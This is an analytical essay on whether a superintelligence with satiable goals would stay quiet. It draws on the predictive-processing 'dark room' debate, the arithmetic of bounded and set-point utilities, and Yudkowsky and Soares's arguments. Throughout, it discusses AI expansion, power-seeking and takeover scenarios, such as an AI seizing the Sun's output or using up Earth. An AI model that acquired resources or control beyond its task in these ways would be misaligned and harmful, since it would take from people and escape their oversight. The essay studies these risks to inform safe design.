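# Whether a superintelligence with satiable goals would stay quiet

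## The dark room objection and its bearing on a satisfied superintelligence

A superintelligence, an AI that far outstrips people at almost everything, might have satiable goals. A goal is satiable if an agent can meet it so fully that nothing further would improve on it. The human want for oxygen comes close. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people who are breathing normally don't keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. If a small share of the world's resources could satisfy a superintelligence in the same way, it might take what it needs and leave the rest of the world alone.

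The oxygen example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building such a machine. In the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they answer "Probably not", mainly because a mind with many wants will keep wanting more if even one of them is insatiable. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* instead proposes that developers deliberately satisfy those of an AI's wants that take few resources to satisfy, so that it can get on with useful work.

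Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, notes that Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that had enclosed the Sun to collect its energy would give up almost nothing by leaving a gap for Earth, but Yudkowsky argues that it would still leave no gap unless it cared about something here. He acknowledges that this assumes some superintelligence would want all the sunlight, when each might instead use a few gigawatts and stop. He briefly defends the assumption on commercial grounds, arguing that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another.

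That may well be right about OpenAI, but it concerns the next AI. Whether the one in the woods would stay there is a separate question. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for more than a decade over a similar one, about whether an animal would stay in a dark room.

### Surprisal, prediction error and action

The dark room objection is directed at predictive processing, the theory that brains predict their input and work to reduce prediction error, the gap between predicted and actual input. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) uses vision to explain the mechanism. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light on the retina, so the brain needs a model of what usually causes such patterns. Each layer of this model predicts the activity of the layer below. When a prediction fails, the error travels up and the higher layer adjusts. General knowledge helps to settle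 details lower down, so someone who hears clanging behind a door marked "kitchen" hears it as pots and pans.

Some errors are only noise. Tourism growth measured in Rio de Janeiro during the Olympics would be a poor estimate of the long-run trend, and a brain that adjusted its model to every such reading would predict badly. The theory therefore includes precision, the confidence attached to a prediction or an error, which determines how much the brain adjusts its model.

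Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model gives to an observation, −ln p, measured in nats. Suppose an agent is in a silent, unlit room, and its model gives a probability of 0.99 to the next second being dark and 0.01 to a flash of light. Darkness then has a surprisal of −ln 0.99, about 0.01 nats, and a flash has −ln 0.01, about 4.6 nats. If flashes come as often as the model predicts, the average is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.6, or roughly 0.06 nats a second. If the agent is instead on a street where eight sights are equally likely each second, each sight has a surprisal of −ln(1/8), about 2.1 nats, so the street is more than thirty times as surprising as the room.

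However, this result depends on the agent's model. If the model assigned darkness a probability of 0.01 and the agent never revised that figure, the agent would accumulate 4.6 nats of surprise for each second in the dark, more than it would on the street.

Surprisal is also different from the feeling of surprise. Sims borrows an example from the philosopher Andy Clark, in which a magician smuggles an elephant onto the stage. The audience feels surprised, but the surprisal is low because such things are fairly probable at a magic show.

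Active inference extends predictive processing by having the brain act to make its predictions come true, as well as adjust its beliefs. On this account, a person who walks to the cafeteria begins by predicting the sights, sounds and muscle sensations of the walk. Because none of these is happening yet, there is prediction error, which the brain could remove by dropping the prediction. Instead, it assigns the error low precision and keeps the prediction, and the person walks until the prediction is true.

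The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the broadest claim. According to his free-energy principle, all living things, from single cells upwards, minimise free energy. Surprisal can never exceed free energy, so lowering free energy limits surprisal. The breadth of a theory matters because, as Sims notes, the dark room poses no problem for a version of predictive processing that covers only perception and so does not predict where an animal will go.

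### The objection and its revival

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark) debate the objection. Thornton imagines arriving at a football match and finding the players running round the edge of the pitch. He could reduce his surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting, but the running surprised him only because he expected football. An agent needs a sensible interpretation of the world before trying to reduce surprise can lead it to act sensibly, and it would be circular to say that reducing surprise supplies that interpretation.

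Suppose the agent works from raw sensory data without interpreting it, and sets the probability of each piece of data equal to the frequency with which it occurs. Such an agent does best by shutting out its senses. If it can't do that, Thornton says, it should "take up position in the nearest 'dark room' and never move again".

If the theory lets agents have any model at all, every behaviour counts as reducing surprise under some model, so the theory is true by definition. If it allows them no substantive model, it makes a definite but absurd prediction about how they behave.

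Thornton presses the point with four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, and all four pick up a blob of pink in the corner of the picture, but they assign probabilities in different ways:

- One treats pink as an unlikely colour for an object in a stadium, moves about to get a sharper view of the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier.
- Another goes by the statistics of the image itself, finds blobs perfectly ordinary and does nothing.
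- Another finds smooth patches of colour improbable, wanders the stadium and ends up in a back room in front of a tartan flag.
- The last understands the world much as people do, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

This is the most useful passage in the dialogue for predicting a machine's behavior from its objective. The same objective produced a collision, idleness, a search or an escape, depending only on the model.

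Friston answered that surprisal exists only relative to a model, so a dark room suits only an animal that evolution or development has led to expect one, as in some cave-dwelling species. Clark agreed that the room would not attract creatures like us, but doubted that the principle alone could explain how we came to be such creatures. Thornton still thought the principle was compatible with far too many kinds of behaviour, and the three did not reach agreement.

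Sims later divided the objection into three complaints: that an agent which minimises surprise should avoid stimulation altogether, that the theory cannot account for play and exploration, and that attempts to repair the theory leave it without content. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, asked whether the puzzle is a legacy of cognitivism, roughly the view that the mind works by processing inner representations.

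The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone brought the dark room objection back to a wide readership in May 2020 with *The Dark Room Problem*. They begin with the obvious reply, that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave. But hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, and they quote the philosopher Colin Klein's prediction: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". A theory built on prediction error has to explain why prediction error, in particular, would send the person out for food.

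Sun and Firestone grant that Friston's answer gets the agent out of the room if the agent predicts that it does not linger in such places. But they worry that self-prediction could be used to explain any behaviour. On this account, people dance because they predict that they will not stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reward faced a similar objection. He suggested that people who talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them are rewarding themselves, and Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain anything.

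Two replies appeared the same year. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, appealed to priors that favour good outcomes such as a full stomach, and Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, appealed to the long-run value of curiosity. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, then proposed a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip with the right balance of salts, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. An agent that expected only bodily comfort should be content to stay there indefinitely, but they doubt that a person would.

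### From the animal to the machine

The dark room objection to a theory of animal behavior is that the theory implies animals would sit still in the dark. They don't, so the theory is wrong or incomplete. The same conclusion about a powerful AI seems like good news, because an AI that settled in a building with a power supply and everything it wanted, and stayed there, might harm nobody.

A defender of predictive processing answers the dark room objection by giving a reason why the agent would leave the room, and any such reason is also a possible reason why an AI would not stay quiet. If people leave because they expect food, friends and hikes, an AI might leave because of expectations it acquired in training. If they leave because exploring now improves their predictions later, a curious AI could have the same motive. The Homeostatic Room is the fairest test of the comparison because a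 superintelligence could build one for itself. Whether it would stay there depends on whether it wants anything the room lacks.

Some researchers have already encountered this problem in machines. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an artificial agent that learns by active inference. Under the conventional formula, when the agent is meant to be exploring, it would choose the actions it expects to learn least from, and so would stay in the part of its environment that it already predicts well. A single scaling parameter was enough to fix this. So, at least in a small artificial agent, one number that the designer controls can determine whether the agent settles or explores.

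*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the idea to reward-seeking agents, using "dark room" for any high-reward state in which an AI tries to remain. The paper's example is a laundry robot that earns reward by cleaning clothes and therefore dirties the clean ones. The example is instructive partly because it fits the name so badly. The robot remains in its high-reward state, but it is constantly active and causes trouble for the clothes' owner. It is also not satiable, because it earns reward from each wash and never has enough.

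These arguments rely on an analogy that has limits. The dispute between Thornton, Friston, Clark and their successors is about animals and people, and the camera robots are only an illustration. An AI need not minimise surprise. Developers do train language models to assign low surprisal to text, but that describes how the models learn, and a system built on one may pursue a different goal. The replies prove nothing directly about such a system, but they suggest good questions to investigate using evidence about the AI itself.

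An agent's power also affects how it would pursue predictability. A mouse that wants a predictable life has to find a quiet place because it cannot make its surroundings quiet. A superintelligence that minimised surprise might instead be able to control everything that could surprise it. An animal's retreat into the dark is therefore weak evidence that a far more powerful agent with the same objective would also retreat.

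### Inactive, quiet and expanding

Thornton's motionless agent is *inactive*, meaning it takes no actions that affect the world. People who hope for a satisfied superintelligence need it only to be *quiet*, which means that it acts only as much as local upkeep requires and takes no resources or control from others. The AI in the woods can wipe the leaves off its solar panel and replace a failed battery from its own stores and still be quiet. *Expansion* is acquiring resources, control or territory beyond what local upkeep requires, whether or not the agent bears anyone ill will.

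Bostrom (2012) mentions the sea squirt in *The Superintelligent Will*. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, which it then needs less. The adult still feeds, but it doesn't look for another rock. A superintelligence that settled in the same way would, unlike the sea squirt, probably keep its intelligence, so it could still notice opportunities and threats and act on them.

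It can also be a mistake to hope for inactivity. An AI that took no action could not repair a fault in its own cooling system, so it would remain satisfied only as long as nothing broke. It is harder to say where upkeep ends. On most views, a fence around the solar panel is upkeep and an army around the woods is not, but the agent might have the same reason for both.

### A machine that wants one red car

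Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom concludes from it that even an AI with a modest-looking goal could have reason to expand without limit. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of the thesis establishes a version of it strong enough to support the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

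A simple case helps to keep these arguments apart. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the same page of their supplement, imagine a superintelligence with a single goal, such as painting a particular car red. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, has an earlier version in which the car is pink and the outcome scores 1 if at least one car is painted and 0 otherwise. Suppose the machine has painted the car red. People who think that satisfied machines would be safe expect it to stop there, apart from touching up scratches. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to spend more energy on making sure that the car is red and on defences against anyone who might repaint it.

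The description of the wish does not settle who is right. It leaves open how long the car must stay red, how the machine knows that it is, and what else the machine's makers built into it without meaning to. Seven checks fill in what is missing, in this order:

1. Can the machine fully meet its goal? "Red today" and "red for ever" are different wishes, and only the first is over by tonight.
2. What do its priors lead it to expect? A prior is what an agent's model expects before the evidence, and a machine that expects company may find an empty garage intolerable.
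3. Does its objective reward information? If so, it has a reason to go out even while the paint is perfect.
4. Will its curiosity run out? A garage holds only so much to learn, and the machine may or may not care about what lies beyond it.
5. Will its surroundings leave it undisturbed? Paint fades, roofs leak and other people own brushes.
6. Would more certainty or power still help it? A machine that is 99.9 per cent sure of the colour could try for 99.99.
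7. Would it stay satisfied as it changes, builds helpers and meets rivals? On another page of the supplement, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a lazy person who sees a chance to create a tireless servant, and takes it because that is the least work.

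## Check whether the goal can be fully met

A wish for a red car doesn't specify how long the car must stay red, or whether the wish can be fully met. One coat of paint might give the machine the highest possible score, or each further coat might raise the score slightly. The score has a limit in both cases, but once the car is nearly as red as a car can be, the machine has a reason to keep painting only in the second case.

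### Caps and ceilings

The simplest way to limit a goal is to cap its score. Let x be the resources an agent spends on its goal, in units where one is enough to achieve it, and let the score be u(x) = min(x, 1), the smaller of x and 1. Half a unit scores 0.5, one unit scores 1, and any further units add nothing to the score.

Suppose a second agent has the score v(x) = 1 − e^(−x). This score also has a ceiling of 1, but never reaches it. At x = 10, the marginal value of resources is about 0.000045 points per unit. That is tiny but positive, so an agent with no other concerns will still seek more resources. Both agents have bounded utility, meaning a score with a ceiling, but only the first has a satiable goal.

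The second agent stops only if acquiring resources takes effort or carries risk. Suppose the effort or risk subtracts a millionth of a point for each unit. The agent then continues until the marginal value, e^(−x), has fallen to a millionth, which happens near x = 13.8. If the agent becomes more capable and the penalty falls to a billionth of a point, it stops near x = 20.7.

An agent that wants only 50% more when its costs fall a thousandfold is fairly modest. With other curves that have the same ceiling, an agent would want much more. If the score is x/(1 + x), the marginal value is 1/(1 + x)², and the agent stops at 999 units when the cost per unit is a millionth and at about 31,600 when it is a billionth. So someone who knows only that an AI has bounded utility can't predict whether it would stop at twenty units or thirty thousand.

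The capped agent has a different weakness, which is that nothing discourages it from taking more than one unit, even though it has no reason to. If it has ordered a thousand tins of paint by mistake, it gains nothing by cancelling the order.

### Set points

An agent with a homeostatic goal tries to hold some quantity at a target, as the body does with its temperature. Too much is as bad as too little, so the agent has a reason to cancel any excess. A simple score of this kind is −(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 1 and falls on both sides.

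| Amount, x | Cap: min(x, 1) | Ceiling: 1 − e^(−x) | Set point: −(x − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.39 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.86 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | −81 |

The best-developed theory of such goals comes from neuroscience. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and the designer usually decides what counts as reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead derived reward from the needs of a body. They call the distance between the body's state and its set point the drive, and an action's reward is how much it reduces the drive.

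Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water. If it drinks 2 units, its drive falls from 3 to 1 and it gets a reward of 2. If it drinks another 2, it ends up 1 unit over, so its drive is still 1 and it gets no reward. A third drink of 2 leaves it 3 units over, with a reward of −2. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) extends the theory to continuous time and finds that an agent still receives a punishment if it keeps consuming past its set point.

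Real animals behave somewhat like this. In the experiments that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, thirsty animals received water partly by mouth and partly through a tube into the stomach. The total amount determined when they stopped drinking, regardless of the route. The simulated agents also took just enough water to reach the set point, but those that got half of it by tube took longer.

Keramati and Gutkin point out a loophole in this definition. Because reward depends on the change in drive, an agent that values future rewards as highly as present ones gets the same total by any route to its set point. If it starts 3 units away and goes straight there, it earns 3. If it first wanders out to a distance of 100, it loses 97 and then earns 100, which is also 3. Discounting the future closes the loophole. If a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much, the detour earns −97 + 90, or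 −7. Even without discounting, this design is better than the laundry robot's, because that robot loses no reward for dirtying clean clothes.

Holding a set point also requires continued action. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to fetch food, and another that learned to shiver at the sound of a bell because cold always followed it. An AI built this way would at best be quiet but still active, and it might act against disturbances before they arrived.

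*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential* (Pihlakas, 2025) recommends making AI safer by giving an agent several goals, each with a set point, or target. The agent's reward is −Σ wᵢ(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)², where wᵢ reflects the importance of each goal. With a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, the agent loses 4 points for making 98 or 102 paperclips and 10,000 for making 200. Squaring also discourages the agent from perfecting one goal while neglecting another. If it misses two targets of weight 1 by 3 each, it loses 18 points, but if it hits one and misses the other by 6, it loses 36. Once every goal is close to its target, Pihlakas expects the agent to be "content to remain idle". A related proposal, *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, gives goals a comfortable range instead of an exact target, which should stop the agent from trying to correct tiny deviations.

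However, a set point penalises excess only in the quantity it applies to. A machine that keeps a greenhouse at 20 degrees loses points at 25 degrees, but it loses none for owning extra power stations, which could help it keep the greenhouse warm in a cold winter. Pihlakas concedes that instrumental goals, such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks, could still be unbounded, and suggests giving those goals diminishing returns. But v(x) also has diminishing returns, and they slow an agent down without ever making it stop. A set point for power stations would work better, but the designers would then need another for each thing the machine might accumulate, or a more general goal of disturbing the world as little as possible. Pihlakas also proposes this general goal, but it is much harder to define than a temperature.

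### End dates and good-enough rules

Some goals come to an end. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave four reasons people may drop a goal: they have achieved it, the result is good enough, they have run out of time, or everything they tried has failed.

A goal with an end date is attractive because it limits what a machine can gain by acting. If the goal is for a car to be red at six this evening, nothing the machine does after six can affect its score. The deadline also restrains the machine beforehand. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an agent with a short time horizon has less to gain from long-term investment in infrastructure. A factory that takes a year to build wouldn't help the machine paint a car by six. The deadline is less reassuring the more the machine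 can do before then.

The wording of a task can hide whether the task ever ends. A critic imagined an AI building a fortress around its paperclips, and Pihlakas replied that whoever ordered 100 paperclips probably means to take them away. An AI that has to *make* 100 paperclips is finished when somebody collects them, but one that has to *keep* 100 paperclips in a bin is never finished and would see the collector as a threat to its goal.

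Simon introduced the idea of satisficing, which means accepting any option above a threshold instead of seeking the best one. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives the example of someone selling a house who would be satisfied with anything over $15,000. Offers tend to come one at a time, so the seller accepts an offer of $16,000 instead of holding out for $25,000.

Simon thought that people raise their threshold for a satisfactory option when they find such options easily and lower it when they don't. If a superintelligence did the same, it would presumably raise its threshold a long way, since it would find most things easy.

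In an appendix, Simon works out what a fully rational seller would do, and the result is even less reassuring. The lowest price the seller should accept today is what they can expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. That final offer will be $15,000 on average, so on the day before it the seller should refuse anything lower. One day earlier the threshold is $16,250, because there is an even chance that the next day's offer will beat $15,000, and if it does it will average $17,500. The threshold approaches $20,000 as the number of remaining days grows. A seller who has many days left and loses nothing by waiting still takes the first offer above a threshold, but that threshold is close to the best price available.

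Simon proposed satisficing as a way for creatures with limited knowledge and computing power to make decisions. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) survey more than sixty years of later research and conclude that it typically does worse than optimising when the agent knows the odds, but can do very well when the odds are unknown. A superintelligence would probably know the odds more often than people do, and so would have less use for satisficing as a shortcut. Its designers could not count on it to keep a threshold that it used only for convenience, so they would have to make the threshold part of what it wanted. Even then, it might choose an alarming option that met the threshold.

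### One insatiable want among many

A real AI might have many wants, as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that one insatiable want is enough to keep its goals from ever being fully met. They give the example of someone who has enough oxygen but also wants to make the world better.

Suppose that an agent's total score is min(x, 1) + εy, where x is oxygen, y is progress on the insatiable want and ε is one billionth. While the agent is short of oxygen, it will hardly think about y, because a unit of oxygen is worth a billion times as much as a unit of y. Once x reaches 1, only y can raise the total, so the agent will put everything it has left into y. This is true for any ε above zero. A small weight therefore delays the pursuit of the insatiable want but does not limit it. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares take little comfort from an AI that could satisfy almost all of its wants with one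 nuclear power station. If a single want were left over, the AI would prefer to spend the rest of the universe on it.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the agent adds its wants together and gives the insatiable one some weight. An agent might instead judge its situation by whichever want is least satisfied. Its score would then be the smaller of min(x, 1) and y, which can't exceed 1 however large y becomes. This rule is coherent, so one insatiable want doesn't have to make the overall goal insatiable, though nobody knows how to make a superintelligence combine its wants this way.

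The argument also assumes that nothing offsets the gain. If each unit of y adds a billionth of a point but getting it subtracts a millionth, the agent won't bother. If getting it subtracts less than a billionth, the agent will start and never have reason to stop, because neither figure changes. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good test for whether effort is what holds people back. They ask those who say they have no great ambitions whether they would want a reliable genie to wipe out malaria. The genie removes nearly all the effort, so anyone who says yes was lazy rather than satisfied.

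A superintelligence also might not be limited by attention as people are. Simon thought that people attend to their many needs largely one at a time, since the human nervous system can do only a few things at once. Someone busy eating dinner, for example, puts off other goals. An AI that could run many processes in parallel would not need to neglect one want to pursue another.

The remaining assumption is that the AI has no opposing want. It might also want, even faintly, to leave people alone, and Yudkowsky's own figure for sunlight suggests how faint that want could be and still lead the AI to spare Earth. Suppose an AI values sunlight in proportion to the amount it collects and would score 1 if it had all of the Sun's output. It would spare Earth if doing so were worth more to it than the 0.00000000045 points it would lose by giving up Earth's share. If its want for sunlight instead levelled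 off like v(x), with the Sun's whole output at x = 10, it would lose about two thousand times less by sparing Earth.

Yudkowsky would not find this reassuring. He compares the request for sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18, and says that Arnault would refuse. The comparison is a good answer to people who think an AI would leave us sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so, but it does not show that a rich agent would refuse to give up a little for something it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares give a better reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement. They argue that the AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way, which is a narrow target. An AI with a faint wish to preserve humanity might, for instance, keep a few dozen people in a vault and use the sunlight itself.

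They also offer chimpanzees as a warning. Many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them, but chimpanzees are endangered because humans also want land and wood. Humanity already has plenty of land but takes the forest anyway, since it can have both. This is good evidence that a desire to leave others alone can be overridden by other desires. It is weaker evidence about a single AI, which would weigh both desires itself, because the people who want the wood are mostly not the people who care about chimpanzees.

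Yudkowsky and Soares describe the sum as a simplification. Their deeper reason is that a mind that keeps pushing the world in some direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little and then stops. They regard this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem. If they are right, it would be hard to train an AI to judge itself by its least satisfied want, or to keep a cap on any want, even if the formula looked good on paper. This claim is about how minds develop, so a formula for combining wants can't prove or disprove it.

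### Satiable but expensive

A satiable goal can still leave other people with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that would be satisfied with one solar system, or one galaxy. A small goal and a large one can both be written as the capped score min(x, 1), with only the size of the unit changing. If one unit is the output of a one-gigawatt power station, the AI can stop after building one. If one unit is the whole output of the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the AI needs 400 million billion times as much power.

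Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI that could find what it needed elsewhere would start on Earth, and that the most straightforward way to reach a few other solar systems might be to use up this planet first. Redwood Research accepts that even satisfying an AI's easily met wants would not make it safe once it was vastly more powerful than humanity.

The resources a goal requires also depend on how long it has to stay met. If a car has to be red at six o'clock this evening, the machine needs a tin of paint and an afternoon. If the car has to stay red forever, the machine will also have to move it before the Sun swells into a red giant in about five billion years.

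## Check what the agent's priors lead it to expect

Suppose the machine has painted its car red and no further work would improve the result. It might still leave the garage if it expects something the garage lacks. In active inference, some priors also serve as goals, so an agent that strongly expects company will go out and find some. Friston's reply to the dark room objection relies on this idea.

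### Two measures of surprise

Friston says the objection confuses two quantities. The first, H(s), is the entropy of the agent's sensations, which measures how much they vary. Anyone could calculate it from a long recording of the sensations without knowing anything about the agent. The second, H(s|m), is the average surprisal of the same sensations under the agent's model, m. In his dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston accepts that H(s) is low in a dark room, but argues that H(s|m) is low there only for an agent that expects the dark, such as a cave animal.

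Suppose a cave animal assigns a probability of 0.98 to the observation "dark" and 0.02 to "light", while a surface animal assigns 0.01 to "dark" and 0.99 to "light". The table gives the average surprisal of each observation in nats.

| Place | H(s) | Cave animal | Surface animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| Always light | 0 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Dark half the time, at random | 0.69 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

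The steadily dark place and the steadily light one have the same H(s), but each suits only one of the animals. Sensations vary the most in the flickering place, yet the surface animal would find it only half as surprising as steady darkness.

An agent can get rid of surprise by changing its beliefs as well as by walking out. Friston describes someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty. They are surprised until they realise they have come a day early, and then an empty ground is what they would expect.

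If the builders of an AI know only that it minimises surprisal, they can't use this reply to predict whether it will stay in its building, because that depends on its priors. Thornton saw this flexibility as a weakness in a theory of animals. It is less of a weakness for a machine whose designers choose the priors, although writing priors into a simulated animal is much easier than finding out which ones a large neural network has learned.

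### Optimistic predictions

Friston's reply needs an explanation of why an animal would keep expecting food when all the evidence points to hunger. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that animals are optimists. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, so the prediction error grows until the animal eats.

This optimism has to stay within limits. People who expect a sham painkiller to work feel less pain, and the effect varies with their confidence. But if they expect too much, they are soon disappointed and become less confident about the future. Van de Cruys and colleagues also point out that depression seems to go with greater realism and less motivation, which suggests that some unjustified optimism helps motivate people.

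Bodily needs don't always come first, either. For a time, a hunger striker gives a political expectation more precision than the expectation of a full stomach. People also learn expectations from parents and friends, or by repeating an action until it becomes a habit.

Sun and Firestone's Homeostatic Room, with its drip and thermostat, satisfies every bodily expectation, so whether an agent stays there depends on what else it expects. Suppose the agent expects to be comfortable on any given day with probability 0.98 and to see a friend with probability 0.9, and treats the two as independent. A comfortable day alone then has a surprisal of 0.02 + 2.3, or about 2.3 nats. Almost all of that comes from the missing friend, so a better thermostat would barely reduce it. Similarly, giving a superintelligence all the electricity and cooling it could use might not keep it quiet if it also expects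 other things.

### Predictions that do the work of desires

Sun and Firestone accept that an agent this optimistic would leave even the Homeostatic Room. They object that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction of a day spent meditating alone might please an ascetic but disappoint someone who hoped to have dinner with friends. Predictive processing was supposed to replace beliefs and desires with predictions alone, and they argue that the appeal to optimism implicitly reintroduces desires.

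That is a fair objection to a theory that claims to do without desires, but it matters less to an engineer. If a machine stays at home because its makers gave it a firm expectation of doing so, they needn't care whether that expectation counts as a desire.

Sun and Firestone's other objection, which would worry an engineer more, is that people don't always act to make their predictions come true. If you predict that you will drink too much on an evening out, you might take less cash or ask your friends to keep an eye on you. If people did act to fulfil their predictions, you would drink more, and the friends you warned would encourage you. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't usually try to cause one.

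Sun and Firestone consider two possible solutions. Perhaps people don't know what they really predict, or perhaps the real prediction is "I'll drink too much or I'll prevent it". The first implies that people are implausibly ignorant of their own minds. The second has to explain how the brain chooses between the alternatives. Neither accounts for people who expect the worst and do nothing. The fault could be dangerous in a machine. An AI guarding a garage should lock the door if it predicts a burglary, but one that worked like this might leave it open.

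Klein (2018) also argued, in *What do predictive coders want?*, that the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either fit the evidence badly or require an unmanageable amount of computation. *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter (Klein 2020), added that correcting errors can take too long when a lion is approaching. Klein compares it to feeding a fussy toddler who rejects kiwi, then toast, then Vegemite. With a hundred possible snacks and only yes or no as feedback, a parent would need about fifty attempts on average. A more detailed error signal would speed things up, but then the brain might as well send the whole picture.

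This objection concerns brains, which have little space and energy to spare, so it is weaker against a machine with plenty of both. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that the theory fits the machine poorly, not whether the machine would stay in its garage.

Klein has another argument that does apply to machines. Sun and Firestone drew on it in their first article, and *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, sets it out in full. A prediction such as "when I'm thirsty, I drink water" has to resist evidence. Otherwise a thirsty animal could remove the prediction error by predicting that it will stay thirsty. But someone who learns that the water is contaminated ought to revise the prediction at once. The prediction therefore has to be both fixed and revisable. It could include exceptions for contaminated water, religious fasts and hunger strikes, but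 the list would never end, and it is hard to see how an animal could be born with it.

Junker and colleagues argue that the dispute has persisted partly because predictive processing is now two theories. In the older, optimistic version, an agent has only predictions, some of them very resistant to change. In the newer version, the agent's preferences are separate from its beliefs about the world. It plans by minimising expected free energy, which combines the information it expects to gain with *risk*, a measure of how far the outcomes it expects are from the ones it prefers.

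They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives somewhere entirely blue. It learns to expect blue and goes on preferring red. Because it can expect one thing and want another, it can predict a burglary and lock the door. Junker and colleagues call such an agent Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, because it needs both beliefs and desires to act. Sun and Firestone's objections and Klein's dilemma still apply to the older version, but the newer version avoids them by conceding that agents have something very like desires.

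This concession helps anyone checking an agent because it separates what the agent believes from what it prefers, which the older theory treats as one question. An accurate belief that the world is blue won't keep the agent quiet. If it strongly prefers red and has plenty of paint, it has a reason to paint the neighbours' houses red.

### A vehicle that keeps driving

Baltieri and Buckley trace the dark room paradox to a different assumption, that an agent should have an accurate model of its world. An agent that has one, and wants only to reduce its errors, might well look for somewhere easy to model. But an agent can get by with a model that hardly describes the world at all.

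Baltieri and Buckley (2017) had already simulated an example in *An active inference implementation of phototaxis*, a round vehicle with two light sensors and two wheels. The vehicle's model contains only an expectation that each wheel will turn at a speed that matches the brightness at the sensor on the opposite side. It doesn't include the position of the lamp or of the vehicle. When the lamp is to the left, the left sensor is brighter, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the light. It also speeds up as it gets closer.

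The vehicle's free energy fell to its minimum in less than a tenth of a second, while the drive to the lamp took about two seconds. So for most of the journey the vehicle had almost no error left to remove, and it kept driving because its model predicted that it would. An AI could be just as active with every expectation met if its priors described a way of behaving instead of a state to reach.

Baltieri and Buckley then changed the precisions so that the vehicle gave high weight to the readings from its wheels, which began at rest, and low weight to the rule that links light to movement. This suppressed the vehicle's movement. The pattern held across ten vehicles with each setting, with random starting positions and some noise in the precisions. The rule was the same in both settings, so predicting whether a machine will move requires knowing how much weight it gives its priors as well as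 what they are.

The experiment supports the diagnosis for simple creatures. Its implications for a superintelligence are less clear, because a superintelligence would probably have an accurate model of the world. Such a model is useful for almost any goal.

### Lowering the goal

The stationary vehicle illustrates a second way to rest. An agent whose expectations don't match the world can change the expectations.

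Suppose a machine looks after a greenhouse with a set point of 20 degrees, and the thermometer reads 10. Let p be the precision of the set point and q the precision of the reading. With the simplest form of Baltieri and Buckley's formula, and leaving out terms that depend only on the precisions, the machine's expectation μ settles where this quantity is smallest:

½[p(μ − 20)² + q(μ − 10)²]

The answer is a weighted average, (20p + 10q)/(p + q). If the precisions are 9 to 1 in favour of the set point, the machine expects 19 degrees, and the heater has to raise the temperature by 9 degrees to match. If they are 1 to 9, it expects 11 degrees, and the heater has to raise the temperature by only 1.

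The second machine isn't at rest, even though it looks nearly satisfied. By the formula, both machines score 45, and either could reduce its score to zero by warming the greenhouse to 20 degrees. As long as the set point stays at 20, the machine has a reason to use the heater whenever it can, so it would stay at rest only if the set point fell as well.

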